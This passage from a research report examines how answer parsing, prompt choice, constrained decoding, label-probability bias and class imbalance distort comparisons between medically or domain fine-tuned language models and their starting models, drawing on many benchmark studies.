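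Another way round the problem is to change the questions. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, at first required an exact match and marked "the entire limb" wrong because the answer key had an underscore between the last two words. Its developers then replaced some of these questions with versions that listed the permitted answers, and the share of models that got one such question right rose from zero to 96 per cent. They point out that the models may already have known the answer, or that the list may have made the question easier. The lenient program has the advantage of reading replies the models have already written, so it cannot have helped them find the answer.

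Which score to report depends on its purpose. If a hospital's software has to read an answer letter from each reply, the strict score is the relevant one, because a reply the software can't read is useless. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) ranks models by strict scores for this kind of reason, and uses lenient reading only to find out why a model failed. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual knowledge test, began with a strict program, added a lenient one after its developers looked at how models replied, and calculates both scores. The lenient score is a better measure of what medical training taught a model, and the gap between the two scores shows how much of a gain comes from format.

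These problems aren't limited to smaller open-weight models. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition based on puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, reading the models' answers more accurately raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0, and never lowered a score.

### Better at one format, worse at the rest

Medical training made EuroLLM-22B far more reliable at ending its MMLU-Pro replies in the required words, but its IFEval score fell by five to six points. The contrast was sharper in the two trained Apertus models, which failed well over half of the IFEval prompts even though the strict program could read 99.9 per cent of their answers to medical exam questions.

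Both changes could come from the same training. Nearly nine in ten training examples were multiple-choice questions, so the models practised choosing an option in their teacher's style several hundred thousand times. Medical exam questions seldom ask for a reply without commas or with exactly three bullet points, so the models had little practice at adapting the form of an answer to the request. A model can learn to end with its choice regardless of the prompt's instructions about form, much as mT5 learned to write "True" or "False". This would be a milder format specialisation than mT5's, since even Apertus-8B satisfied 39 per cent of the IFEval prompts.

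The results for Apertus-8B suggest that it learned something quite specific. Its share of unparsed answers fell from 1.0 to 0.1 per cent on medical exams, but only from 11.9 to 10.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro, which required a different closing phrase. EuroLLM-22B's improvement did carry over to MMLU-Pro, so this varies between models. In all of these tests, a model and its medical version received the same prompt, and choosing a prompt separately for each might have narrowed or widened the gaps.

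Other medical evaluations could easily fail to show the loss of instruction-following. On HealthBench, where a language model grades free-text answers against criteria written by physicians, all six medical versions scored higher than their starting models. Apertus-8B gained 16.1 points, but its answers also became three times as long, and correcting for length reduced the gain to 6.1 points. Only two of the six models declined on HealthBench's separate score for instruction-following. In another comparison, on difficult patient cases, the medical version of Apertus-70B had a win rate of 89.7 per cent against its starting model, by majority vote of three judge models. Length explains little of that preference, since the win rate under one of the judges was still 85.8 per cent when the answers were similar in length.

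A clinician who wants a detailed opinion on a difficult case may therefore do better with the medical version of Apertus-70B, while one who needs only the dose, in a fixed format, may do better with the starting model. Many requests require both knowledge and following instructions about format. Tang and colleagues tested this combination on mathematics problems, where specialised models scored 21.3 per cent on the "hard" measure of instruction-following, compared with 50.1 per cent for their starting models.

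## Medical models compared with their starting models, each with its own best prompt

Giving a medical model and its starting model the same prompt, as Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues did, can favour one of them. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, therefore searched for a good prompt for each model separately. Most of the medical models did not reliably beat their starting models. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, extended the comparison from seven medical language models to ten and added questions about clinical notes.

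### Ten pairs of models

The ten models have 7 to 70 billion parameters, and their developers started from versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 or Mistral. Thirteen of the text datasets test medical knowledge, mostly with exam questions. Another eight use real clinical notes and ask, for instance, whether a patient has asthma or what an abbreviation stands for. (The paper gives the total as 22 datasets but lists 21.)

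Jeong and colleagues describe the medical training as continued pretraining, but it varied a lot between models. The Meditron models were trained on clinical guidelines and research articles, and the Med42 models on exam questions, flashcards and general conversations. OpenBioLLM's developers have not disclosed their data. Some of the starting models were already instruction-tuned, while others had only been pretrained. A difference between the two models in a pair can therefore come from training on medical text, training on answering requests, or both.

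Jeong and colleagues left the three Med42 models out of the medical-knowledge comparisons because those models had already been trained on the datasets used. They left out Clinical-Camel-70B's results on the two versions of MedQA, a medical licensing exam, for the same reason. That leaves 89 comparisons on medical knowledge.

### How they chose the prompts

The prompts come from a small grammar that varies the headings, capitalization, punctuation and spacing. One version puts "OPTIONS –" above the choices and labels the first one "A )", while another uses "CHOICES –" and "[A]". The grammar does not vary the instruction to choose an option, so the search covers the prompt's layout more than its wording.

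For each model and dataset, Jeong and colleagues combined 11 prompt formats (ten random ones and a default) with ten sets of three worked examples, which gave 110 candidates. They tried every candidate on up to 500 validation questions and used the most accurate one for the final test, which had separate questions. In a second condition, the prompts had no worked examples, so there were only 11 formats to choose from. If a medical model's developers had published a complete format for such questions, Jeong and colleagues kept it and varied only the examples.

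The choice of best prompt was imprecise for nine of the 13 medical-knowledge datasets, which have only 11 to 33 validation questions each. With 11 questions, one more right answer raises accuracy by nine points, and several of the 110 candidates will often tie for first place. This affects both models in a pair, but the prompt that scored highest on so few questions may not be the best overall.

### How they decided wins, ties and losses

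Medical test sets can be small, so one model may score higher by luck. Jeong and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate the role of luck. They drew questions at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, until they had a new set of the same size. They then subtracted the starting model's accuracy on this set from the medical model's, and repeated this 10,000 times. If the middle 95 per cent of the differences were all above zero, the medical model won. If they were all below zero, it lost, and otherwise the two models tied.

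A tie on a small test does not show that two models are equally good. Suppose two models answer 100 questions, and only the medical model is right on 13 of them and only the starting model on 7. The medical model is six points ahead, but the interval would run from about −3 to 15 points, which includes zero, so the result would be a tie. With the same proportions on the 4,183 questions of MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exams, the interval would run from about 5 to 7 points and the medical model would win.

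### Results with separate prompts

The table shows how often the medical models won, tied and lost when each model had its own best prompt. For free answers, a program searched the model's reply for the correct option and marked the reply wrong if it matched more than one option. Under constrained decoding, the model could output only the option letters.

| Questions | Worked examples | Free answers: won / tied / lost (%) | Constrained decoding: won / tied / lost (%) |
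|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | None | 9.0 / 56.2 / 34.8 | 16.9 / 68.5 / 14.6 |
| Medical knowledge | Three | 12.4 / 49.4 / 38.2 | 11.2 / 74.2 / 14.6 |
| Clinical notes | None | 28.0 / 36.0 / 36.0 | 34.7 / 37.3 / 28.0 |
| Clinical notes | Three | 26.7 / 16.7 / 56.7 | 33.3 / 23.3 / 43.3 |

The medical models did worst on clinical notes with three examples, winning eight comparisons, tying five and losing 17. There were only 30 comparisons because five of the eight datasets had notes too long to leave room for examples. Two of the remaining three test the meaning of abbreviations, so the result is weak evidence about clinical notes in general. These two also have more than 3,000 test questions each, so even small differences count as wins or losses, which probably explains why there were so few ties.

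Constrained decoding removed more than half of the losses on medical knowledge. With three examples in the prompt, BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost on 12 of the 13 datasets when it answered freely but on only three when it had to choose a letter. Meditron-7B went from ten losses to none. Much of these two models' deficit therefore seems to have come from the form of their answers. But nearly all of the removed losses became ties, so constrained decoding did not make the two models better than their starting models.

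Two models did very well on clinical notes without examples. Clinical-Camel-70B won on seven of the eight datasets and Med42-v1-70B on six, and neither lost on any. Both had trained on conversations, while their starting model, Llama-2-70B, had only been pretrained. Jeong and colleagues suggest that this difference exaggerates the medical gain, because Llama-2-70B may not respond properly without examples. Only three of the datasets had a version with three examples. On those, Clinical-Camel won on none and lost on two, although Med42-v1 still won on two. The largest gains, of about 20 points, were on datasets without such a version. Clinical-Camel also won on seven of eight with constrained decoding, so unreadable answers from Llama-2-70B cannot be the whole explanation. Clinical-Camel may have understood the task better, or it may have learned something useful about clinical notes.

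### One prompt for both models

Jeong and colleagues then repeated the comparison using the medical model's best prompt for both models. Write M(p) for the medical model's accuracy with prompt p, S(p) for the starting model's, and m and s for the prompts chosen for each:

gap with separate prompts = M(m) − S(s)

gap with one prompt = M(m) − S(m)

The medical model's accuracy is the same in both lines. The second gap is larger by S(s) − S(m), the drop in the starting model's accuracy when it is given the prompt chosen for the medical model instead of its own.

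The table shows the effect on medical-knowledge questions when the prompt includes three worked examples and the statistical test is still applied. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Jeong and colleagues report for each model in the 2024 paper.

| Prompt | Answers | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own | Free | 11 | 44 | 34 |
| Medical model's for both | Free | 21 | 57 | 11 |
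| Each model's own | Constrained | 10 | 66 | 13 |
| Medical model's for both | Constrained | 18 | 68 | 3 |

With free answers, the medical models went from losing three times as often as they won to winning about twice as often as they lost. Clinical-Camel changed most clearly, from no wins and four losses on 11 datasets to six wins and no losses. On one of these datasets, its best prompt introduced each question with "\*\*Question\*\*=", while Llama-2-70B's used "### Question:". The two prompts had the same instruction and, apart from the choice of worked examples, differed little otherwise.

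The effect was larger without worked examples. For the six models other than Clinical-Camel, using one prompt raised wins from 5 to 29 out of 78 and cut losses from 30 to 11. Constrained decoding made the effect smaller, but wins across all seven models still rose from 15 to 29 out of 89.

Many evaluations also skip the statistical test and count any higher score as a win. None of the publications that introduced these medical models tested for significance. The next table shows the results when both shortcuts are taken, using prompts without worked examples.

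| Questions | Answers | Medical wins, separate prompts and a test (%) | Medical wins, one prompt and no test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | Free | 9.0 | 74.2 |
| Medical knowledge | Constrained | 16.9 | 68.0 |
| Clinical notes | Free | 28.0 | 60.0 |
| Clinical notes | Constrained | 34.7 | 61.6 |

The prompt does not account for all of these increases. Without a test there are almost no ties, so two equally good models would each win about half the time. Still, 74.2 per cent is well above half, and a reader who saw only that figure would conclude that medical training usually helps.

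BioMistral-7B's results went the other way. With three worked examples and free answers, it won on six of 13 datasets when each model had its own prompt, but on none when its starting model, a version of Mistral, received BioMistral's prompt. The format recommended for BioMistral ends with "Answer:" and an open bracket, so the model only has to supply the letter. The grammar could not generate such an ending, so the search for Mistral's best prompt never tried one. With constrained decoding, BioMistral won on only one dataset under either procedure, so most of its six wins probably came from Mistral answering in the wrong form. Without examples, BioMistral won on four datasets whichever prompt Mistral had, so some of its advantage was probably real.

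An equal search should therefore try the same candidates on both models, including any format that one developer recommends. This matters for anyone who rewords a prompt to see whether a specialised model has kept an ability. Suppose a medical model scores 50 per cent with the usual prompt and 60 with a better one, while its starting model scores 58 and 66. The medical model has gained ten points, but its deficit has shrunk only from eight points to six. Most of the gain comes from a prompt that helps both models, and only two points of it count as recovering what medical training cost. (Picking the best of many prompts also inflates the chosen score somewhat, for both models.)

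### Small gains after further fine-tuning

The medical models did better when Jeong and colleagues first fine-tuned both models in each pair on the dataset's training questions. They used LoRA and tried 15 combinations of settings for each model. On the four medical-knowledge datasets with enough training data, the medical models won 53.8 per cent of comparisons and tied the rest. Their average advantage was only 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, 90.7 per cent of comparisons were ties.

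Even BioMedGPT-LM-7B, which had lost almost every comparison with free answers, won on three of the four medical-knowledge datasets. Cheng and colleagues had found a similar pattern after continued pretraining on raw text. Medical training seems to have given these models something useful that the prompts did not bring out, perhaps stored facts or parameters from which the exam task was easier to learn. The models built on Llama 3 tended to win less often than those built on Llama 2, perhaps because the newer starting models already knew more medicine.

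### Newer medical models

All ten medical models date from 2023 or 2024, and every question had a fixed set of answers. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their tests might have missed a benefit in newer models or in tasks such as writing advice for patients. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports a large gap between exam performance and accuracy on decisions drawn from real hospital data, so results on exam questions may not carry over to clinical work.

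The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. For the 19 benchmarks that a program can score, it ranked models by their weighted win rate against the others. Google's MedGemma-27B scored 0.502 and its starting model, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.461. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma also beat its starting model, by 0.378 to 0.321. The size of AntAngelMed's gain over Ling Flash 2.0 is unclear, because the paper's text gives 0.552 against 0.517 and a table gives 0.489 against 0.487. Baichuan-M3 scored slightly below its starting model, a general Qwen3 model, on the program-scored benchmarks (0.598 against 0.603), but clearly above it on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516).

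Warner and colleagues used one prompt per benchmark for all models, usually the benchmark's original. They had not tuned these prompts for the medical models, so the bias that Jeong and colleagues found may not apply, but a shared prompt can still suit one model better by chance. Their scoring program accepted the letter, the text of the option or both, because medical models and smaller models had been more likely in early tests to choose the right answer but ignore format instructions. Jeong and colleagues' program was stricter about ambiguous replies, which may partly explain why their medical models lost more often.

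Other comparisons are mixed. In *Evaluating Prompting Strategies with MedGemma for Medical Order Extraction (2025)*, MedGemma beat Gemma on every measure at picking out a doctor's orders from a conversation. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* reports consistent gains from continued pretraining on German medical text. General models have usually seen less medical text in German than in English, so German may leave more room for improvement.

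By contrast, *CareMedEval dataset (2025)* tested the critical reading of scientific articles and found a significant difference in only one pair of models, which was not MedGemma and Gemma 3, as those two scored about the same. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering (2025)* used open-ended questions about patient records and a bootstrap test much like Jeong and colleagues'. It found no significant difference between the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the lack of a clear benefit extends beyond multiple-choice questions.

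Newer medical models are also sensitive to prompts. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) found that the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 47.6 per cent on MedMCQA when asked only for the answer, 41.9 per cent when asked to reason first, and 35.7 per cent when the prompt included three worked examples. They conclude that prompting methods developed for general models do not transfer to medical ones. But they did not test Gemma, its starting model, which might have reacted in the same way, so their results do not show that medical training caused the sensitivity.

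McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) did test both in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, using 4-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma and Gemma that can read images. They showed the models 100 chest X-rays, half from patients with pneumonia, and asked about each X-ray with six prompts. The table gives results for four of the prompts.

| Prompt | Gemma correct (%) | MedGemma correct (%) | Gemma gave no clear answer (%) |
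|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A) pneumonia or B) no pneumonia | 56 | 56 | 6 |
| Choose A) no pneumonia or B) pneumonia | 52 | 75 | 1 |
| Is the image normal? | 56 | 70 | 0 |
| Does the image contain pneumonia? | 15 | 72 | 84 |

MedGemma's lead over Gemma ranged from 0 to 57 points, depending on the prompt. The largest lead was almost entirely due to Gemma giving a clear answer for only 16 of the 100 images. It was right on 15 of those 16, possibly because it answered only the easy ones.

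When each model uses the best of its six prompts, MedGemma still has a substantial lead over Gemma, 76 per cent to 56. However, the same 100 images were used to pick the prompts and to measure the scores. Gemma had the higher average score on tissue images of breast cancer, and McLaughlin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from medical training across their four tasks.

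## Restricting answers to fixed labels

Gemma's low score with one of the chest X-ray prompts came mostly from unclear answers, so it was a poor measure of what the model could recognize in the images. Researchers can avoid this problem by restricting answers to a fixed set of labels, such as "yes" and "no" or the letters A to D. They can ask the model for a label, force it to produce one, or compare the probabilities it assigns to the labels.

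### Asking, forcing and comparing

A fixed-label prompt lists the permitted answers and asks for only one of them. The model can still write anything, so some replies may be unreadable as a label. Constrained decoding rules out, at each step, every token that could not continue a permitted label.

Comparing probabilities needs no written reply at all. A program calculates how probable the model finds each label in the set L as a continuation of the prompt, and takes the highest:

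chosen label = the y in L with the highest p(y | prompt)

If a label has several tokens, p(y | prompt) is the product of their probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Longer labels therefore tend to have lower probabilities.

When every label is a single token, constrained decoding that always takes the most probable token selects the same label as this formula. With longer labels, they can select different ones. Suppose the labels are "present", "not present" and "not clear". If the model gives "present" a probability of 0.4 and "not" a probability of 0.6 as the first word, constrained decoding starts with "not". But if the two possible second words are equally likely, "not present" and "not clear" each have a probability of 0.3, so comparing whole labels would select "present".

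Of these methods, only the fixed-label prompt tests whether a model follows an instruction about how to format its answer. The other two impose the format, so a model that would have replied with a chess game can get the same credit as one that would have replied "C". They can still test whether a model understands what the labels stand for if the prompt swaps the labels' usual meanings, as Shiono and colleagues did with film reviews. But a forced label may differ from the answer the model would reach by working through the question, as may have happened with the Apertus models on ARC-Challenge.

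### Points for guessing

Forced answers also earn some marks by luck. If a program picks at random among k options whenever it cannot read a reply, the expected rise in the score is:

expected rise = share of unreadable replies / k

If 40 per cent of replies are unreadable and each question has four options, constrained decoding raises the score by 10 points from guessing alone. With two options, the gain is 20 points. A researcher who switches to constrained decoding should therefore add this gain to the old score before comparing it with the new one.

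The scoring programs of some published tests select an option at random when they can't extract the model's answer. The program for *MRAG-Bench* (2024), a test of questions about images, does this after three other methods fail. It first looks for an option letter, then for the text of an option, and then uses GPT-3.5 to extract the answer.

Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, examined the scoring programs of eight published tests for models that read images and found that six could record an answer the model had not given. One of the six was the program for MMAD, a test that asks about industrial parts, such as whether one is defective. When the program cannot find an option letter, it picks the option whose spelling is closest to the reply, however distant the match. One model replied "The object is a nail" to a yes-or-no question, and the program recorded "Yes",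 the correct answer.

Two of the five general models tested, Pixtral-12B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, often failed to give a letter, although the prompt directly asked for one. The table shows their scores on the same 1,670 replies under two rules.

| Model | Replies without a clear letter (%) | Score if these count as wrong (%) | Score with the closest spelling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 29 | 44.4 | 65.6 |
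| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 37 | 52.2 | 74.1 |

The other three models gave clean letters, and their scores were the same under both rules. Raising the length limit from 16 to 64 tokens made little difference to the two models that did not give clean letters, so the limit was not the main cause.

Human readers then checked 110 of the replies without a letter and found that the model had committed to an option in only 23 per cent of them, and to the correct option in 17 per cent. The closest-spelling rule marked 72 per cent as correct. Random guessing between two options would have given 50 per cent, but the rule tended to choose the option that was more often correct. A result well above chance can therefore come from the scoring rule. Counting all 110 replies as wrong would have made the score too low, because 17 per cent gave the right answer in words.

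### When one label always looks more probable

Comparing probabilities avoids unreadable replies, but some words are more probable than others whatever the question. Hasan and Lwowski found that this bias affected the scores.

A model might give "yes" an average probability of 0.60 and "no" an average of 0.10 over many questions, but give them 0.45 and 0.15 on one question. The formula selects "yes", although "yes" is less probable than usual on this question and "no" is more probable. Dividing each probability by its average gives 0.75 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no", which reverses the choice. This correction doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the averages come from the model's own outputs.

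*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) applies a correction of this kind to reasoning tests with three possible labels. Using uncorrected probabilities, Qwen3.5-9B performed no better than chance, even when the labels had equal numbers of tokens. Rewording seldom helped, and the failure persisted in 87 to 96 per cent of the configurations tested across 20 variants of the prompt and labels. But the models' probabilities did contain useful information about individual questions. After the researchers added a fixed offset to each label's score, estimated from examples without answers, the predictions of the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models beat randomly shuffled versions of themselves by 29 and 31 points.

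A low score from label probabilities is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning erased knowledge. Training on mostly "yes" answers could make "yes" more probable for every question, which could lower the score on a balanced test even if the model distinguishes the questions as well as before. Fitting a separate offset to the label probabilities of the fine-tuned model and its starting model would help to distinguish lost knowledge from a shift towards one label.

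### A medical model told to reply with a letter

Models do not always answer with a label when the prompt asks for one. In *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave six models 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam and the instruction "Respond with only a single letter and nothing more." One was PMC-LLaMA-13B, a Llama model specialised on biomedical papers and textbooks. The study was mainly about how misleading remarks affect a model's answers, but the results below are from runs without such remarks.

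PMC-LLaMA often did not follow the instruction, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 look for an answer anywhere in its reply. They still found no usable choice in 18.7 per cent of replies. That share was higher with worked examples. The last column is the reported accuracy, which excludes unusable replies, multiplied by the share of usable replies.

| Worked examples in the prompt | No usable answer (%) | Accuracy among usable answers (%) | Right answers out of all questions (%) |
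|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 33.4 | 27.2 |
| One | 21.9 | 31.7 | 24.8 |
| Two | 30.2 | 33.4 | 23.3 |

Reported accuracy was the same with two examples as with none, but with two examples the model gave usable correct answers to about four fewer questions per hundred. Some of its replies named several options or none. Others began a new patient case, much as a pretrained-only model might continue an exam paper.

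Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that the longer prompts strained the model's limited capacity for text. The examples were also unusual, because they were used to warn the model about reasoning errors and the first showed a wrong answer. *M-QALM* (Subramanian, Schlegel and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 models on medical questions and found that a single ordinary example made models keep to the multiple-choice format better. In that comparison, PMC-LLaMA scored 54 per cent on questions from the same licensing exam.

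Unusable replies cannot explain the gap between 33.4 and 54 per cent, because the lower figure already excludes them. The two studies used different prompts and probably differed in other details, so the gap does not measure the effect of rewording. Subramanian and colleagues tested PMC-LLaMA in the same way as the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1, which Schmidgall and colleagues name as its starting model. Across their multiple-choice tests, Llama 1 averaged 44.1 per cent and PMC-LLaMA 53.7. A model can evidently improve on medical questions and still be unreliable at replying with a letter. Schmidgall and colleagues did not include the starting model, so it is unknown whether medical training made PMC-LLaMA less reliable at this.

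### General models fail at this too

Models can fail when answers are restricted to fixed labels, even without domain fine-tuning. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) tested 20 general instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They varied only the option labels, using letters, numbers or Roman numerals. They told the models to reply with only the label, and the scoring program accepted nothing else.

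| Labels | Average score on MMLU (%) | Replies with a permitted label on MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 63.1 | 98.8 |
| A, B, C, D | 42.2 | 51.2 |
| I, II, III, IV | 32.6 | 44.1 |

The labels go up to ten on MMLU-Pro. Switching from letters to numbers raised the average MMLU score by 21 points, although it gave the models no information about the questions. Many of the rejected replies were numbers that the models wrote when asked for letters or Roman numerals. When Lim and Lim also accepted numbers, the count of models with more than 80 per cent acceptable replies rose from 7 to 13.

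An 8-billion-parameter Llama shows the same pattern as the invented table at the start of this report. On MMLU-Pro it gave a permitted letter in 15.0 per cent of replies and scored 8.4 per cent, while with numbers it gave a permitted label 99.8 per cent of the time and scored 39.4 per cent. Accuracy among its readable answers therefore fell from about 56 to 39 per cent as its score more than quadrupled. The few questions it answered with a letter were probably easier. (Some of the published MMLU-Pro scores for other models are higher than their share of permitted labels, which exact matching makes impossible, so the individual figures need some caution.)

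In another experiment, Lim and Lim deleted the text of the options and left only the labels. Any model that followed the instruction would then have scored about 25 per cent on MMLU by chance. With numbers as labels, the models averaged 23.3 per cent, but with letters they averaged 13.9 per cent. This method tests instruction-following separately from knowledge, and it could be used to compare a specialised model with its starting model.

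Three worked examples raised the share of permitted letters only from 51 to 58 per cent, which was not statistically significant. All the models ran at reduced numerical precision to save memory, which may have made some of them less reliable. Even so, the size of the effect means that a medical model's failure to reply with a letter is evidence of damage from medical training only if its starting model does better with the same labels.

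### Readable and right, counted separately

Fine-tuning can also teach a required format. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on about two million car warranty claims. Given a customer's complaint and a mechanic's diagnosis, the model had to state the repair in a fixed structure. This format allows more possible answers than a list of letters, but the scoring problem is the same.

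The researchers tested 200 claims. They reported the share of replies that contained a usable repair and, separately, the share of those that people judged correct. The last column is the product of the two shares.

| Model | Usable replies (%) | Accuracy among usable replies (%) | Usable and right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no format instructions | 8.0 | 56.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with format instructions | 29.5 | 64.4 | 19.0 |
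| Qwen-Instruct, with format instructions | 97.5 | 62.1 | 60.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 after fine-tuning, no format instructions | 100.0 | 81.5 | 81.5 |

Format instructions quadrupled the starting model's share of usable right answers, mostly because more of its replies became usable. Its two accuracy figures rest on only 16 and 59 replies, so the difference between them could be chance. Fine-tuning helped much more, and Mo and colleagues conclude that the model learned about repairs as well as format. The comparison with Qwen supports this conclusion better than the comparison with the starting DeepSeek model. Qwen answered nearly all the claims in a usable form, so its 62.1 per cent accuracy covers almost the same claims as the fine-tuned model's 81.5 per cent. Some of what the model learned may be how this company's mechanics usually record repairs, but that knowledge is useful for handling the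 company's claims.

Results differed in a study of the US bar exam. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on practice questions from seven areas of law, then tested them on 200 new four-option questions. They varied the number of training questions per area and averaged the results over many prompts, which differed in layout, whether they included a worked example, and whether the answer came before or after the explanation. Unparsed answers counted as wrong. Accuracy among parsed answers is calculated as before.

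| Training questions per area, at most | Llama 2: unparsed (%) | Llama 2: score (%) | Llama 2: accuracy among readable (%) | Llama 3: unparsed (%) | Llama 3: score (%) | Llama 3: accuracy among readable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.7 | 18.5 | 32.3 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 51.5 |
| 1 | 31.0 | 21.9 | 31.7 | 12.5 | 46.1 | 52.7 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 34.1 | 35.0 | 1.6 | 52.5 | 53.4 |
| 225 | 5.0 | 36.8 | 38.7 | 0.7 | 51.6 | 52.0 |

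Training on a single question from each area cut Llama 3's unparsed answers by more than half and raised its score by ten points. Fernandes and colleagues conclude from the fall in unparsed answers and the rise in scores that the models became better at both law and following the prompt, but Llama 3's figures do not support this. Its score rose by 16 points overall, while its accuracy on parsed answers stayed between about 50 and 53 per cent at every training size.

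Llama 2 may have learned some law, since its accuracy among readable answers rose by six points. But about 38 per cent of its answers became readable, and guessing at random on those would have added over nine points, half of its total gain.

In the same study, failure rates varied widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 gave no readable answers to some prompts, while the median prompt had a failure rate of only 6 per cent. With its best prompt, which included a worked example and asked for an explanation and then the answer in JSON, Llama 3 scored 56.9 per cent before fine-tuning. The best result after fine-tuning was 59.0 per cent, or about four more right answers out of 200, and with all the training data the best was 55.7 per cent. For this model, a well-chosen prompt did nearly as well as fine-tuning. Llama 2's best result rose from 33.8 to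 45.1 per cent with fine-tuning, a gain that no prompt had produced alone. The researchers picked the best prompts by their scores on the test questions, so all of these best scores are slightly inflated.

Counting readable answers separately also depends on working software. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to reason in Greek. A bug left a stray marker in front of one model's correct answers, and the language model used as a judge scored them as wrong. After the developers fixed the bug, an apparent loss became a gain. A drop on commonsense questions also came from answer format. The only loss they consider genuine was in following the required answer format, so here fine-tuning seems to have damaged instruction-following more than knowledge.

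### When "yes" is nearly always right

A model can give a permitted label every time and still get a misleading score if one label is much more common than the others. In *DocTalk*, Gohar, Mozumder and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 500 questions and answers about hospital discharge summaries, then tested two of them on a yes-or-no version of PubMedQA. Accuracy rose from 93.1 to 97.7 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 93.5 to 94.3 per cent for the medical model Llama-3-Med42-8B. But 92.8 per cent of the correct answers were "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 92.8 per cent.

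The original *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) has a third answer, "maybe". Experts labelled 1,000 of its questions, 55.2 per cent as "yes", 33.8 per cent as "no" and 11.0 per cent as "maybe". Leaving out "maybe" makes the task easier, because a model no longer has to recognise when a study's evidence is inconclusive. Random guessing then scores a half instead of a third, and always answering "yes" scores 62.0 per cent instead of 55.2. *RAmBLA* (2024), a set of reliability tests for biomedical assistants, uses the yes-or-no questions from this expert-labelled set and records any other reply as "null".

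Dropping "maybe" therefore accounts for only a small part of the 92.8 per cent. That figure exactly matches the share of "yes" answers in a different part of PubMedQA, about 211,000 questions that Jin and colleagues generated automatically as training material. They turned article titles that made a statement into questions, and set the answer to "no" if the verb was negative and "yes" otherwise. Few titles contain a negative finding, so nearly all the answers are "yes". Gohar and colleagues do not name the part they used, but it was very probably this one.

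To account for the imbalance, they use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) as their main measure. It combines the counts of right "yes" answers (TP), right "no" answers (TN), wrong "yes" answers (FP) and wrong "no" answers (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect model has an MCC of 1, and a model whose answers are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of about 0. If a model always answers "yes", TN and FN are both 0, which makes the numerator and denominator 0, so the MCC is set to 0 by convention. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct per 1,000 questions, with counts calculated from the published precision and recall.

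| | Right "yes" | Wrong "no" | Right "no" | Wrong "yes" | Accuracy (%) | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 928 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 92.8 | 0 |
| Before fine-tuning | 863 | 65 | 68 | 4 | 93.1 | 0.66 |
| After fine-tuning | 912 | 16 | 65 | 7 | 97.7 | 0.84 |

The starting model was barely more accurate than always answering "yes", but its MCC shows that it could tell "yes" questions from "no" questions. It correctly answered "no" to 68 of the 72 questions whose answer was "no". After fine-tuning, it got slightly fewer of those right, and nearly all of its improvement came from answering "yes" more often.

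Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the "yes" questions and on the "no" questions, was about 94 per cent both before and after fine-tuning. The MCC rose because about 80 per cent of the model's "no" answers were right, up from 51 per cent. Fine-tuning may have improved the model's reading of abstracts, or it may only have made the model more likely to answer "yes", which helps when "yes" is nearly always right. Adding an offset to the starting model's label probabilities might have produced some of the same gain. For the medical model, the MCC rose only from 0.68 to 0.71.

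Gohar and colleagues also compare their 97.7 per cent with published PubMedQA scores, including 75.2 per cent for GPT-4 and 78.0 per cent for a human expert. The human score comes from the expert-labelled questions, which allow "maybe" as an answer, so that test is harder and much less skewed towards one answer. The highest score from any other system in their comparison is 87.1 per cent. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored more than five points higher than that on DocTalk's version of the test.

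## When the prompt used in training differs from the prompt used later

A model's score can change when option labels switch from letters to numbers or when the text around a question changes. That text includes the chat template and often a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message. The surrounding text is usually the same in every fine-tuning example, so a model may learn to show the new behaviour mainly when that text is present. A different template can then weaken the new behaviour or bring back an older one.

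### Safety instructions after training on arithmetic

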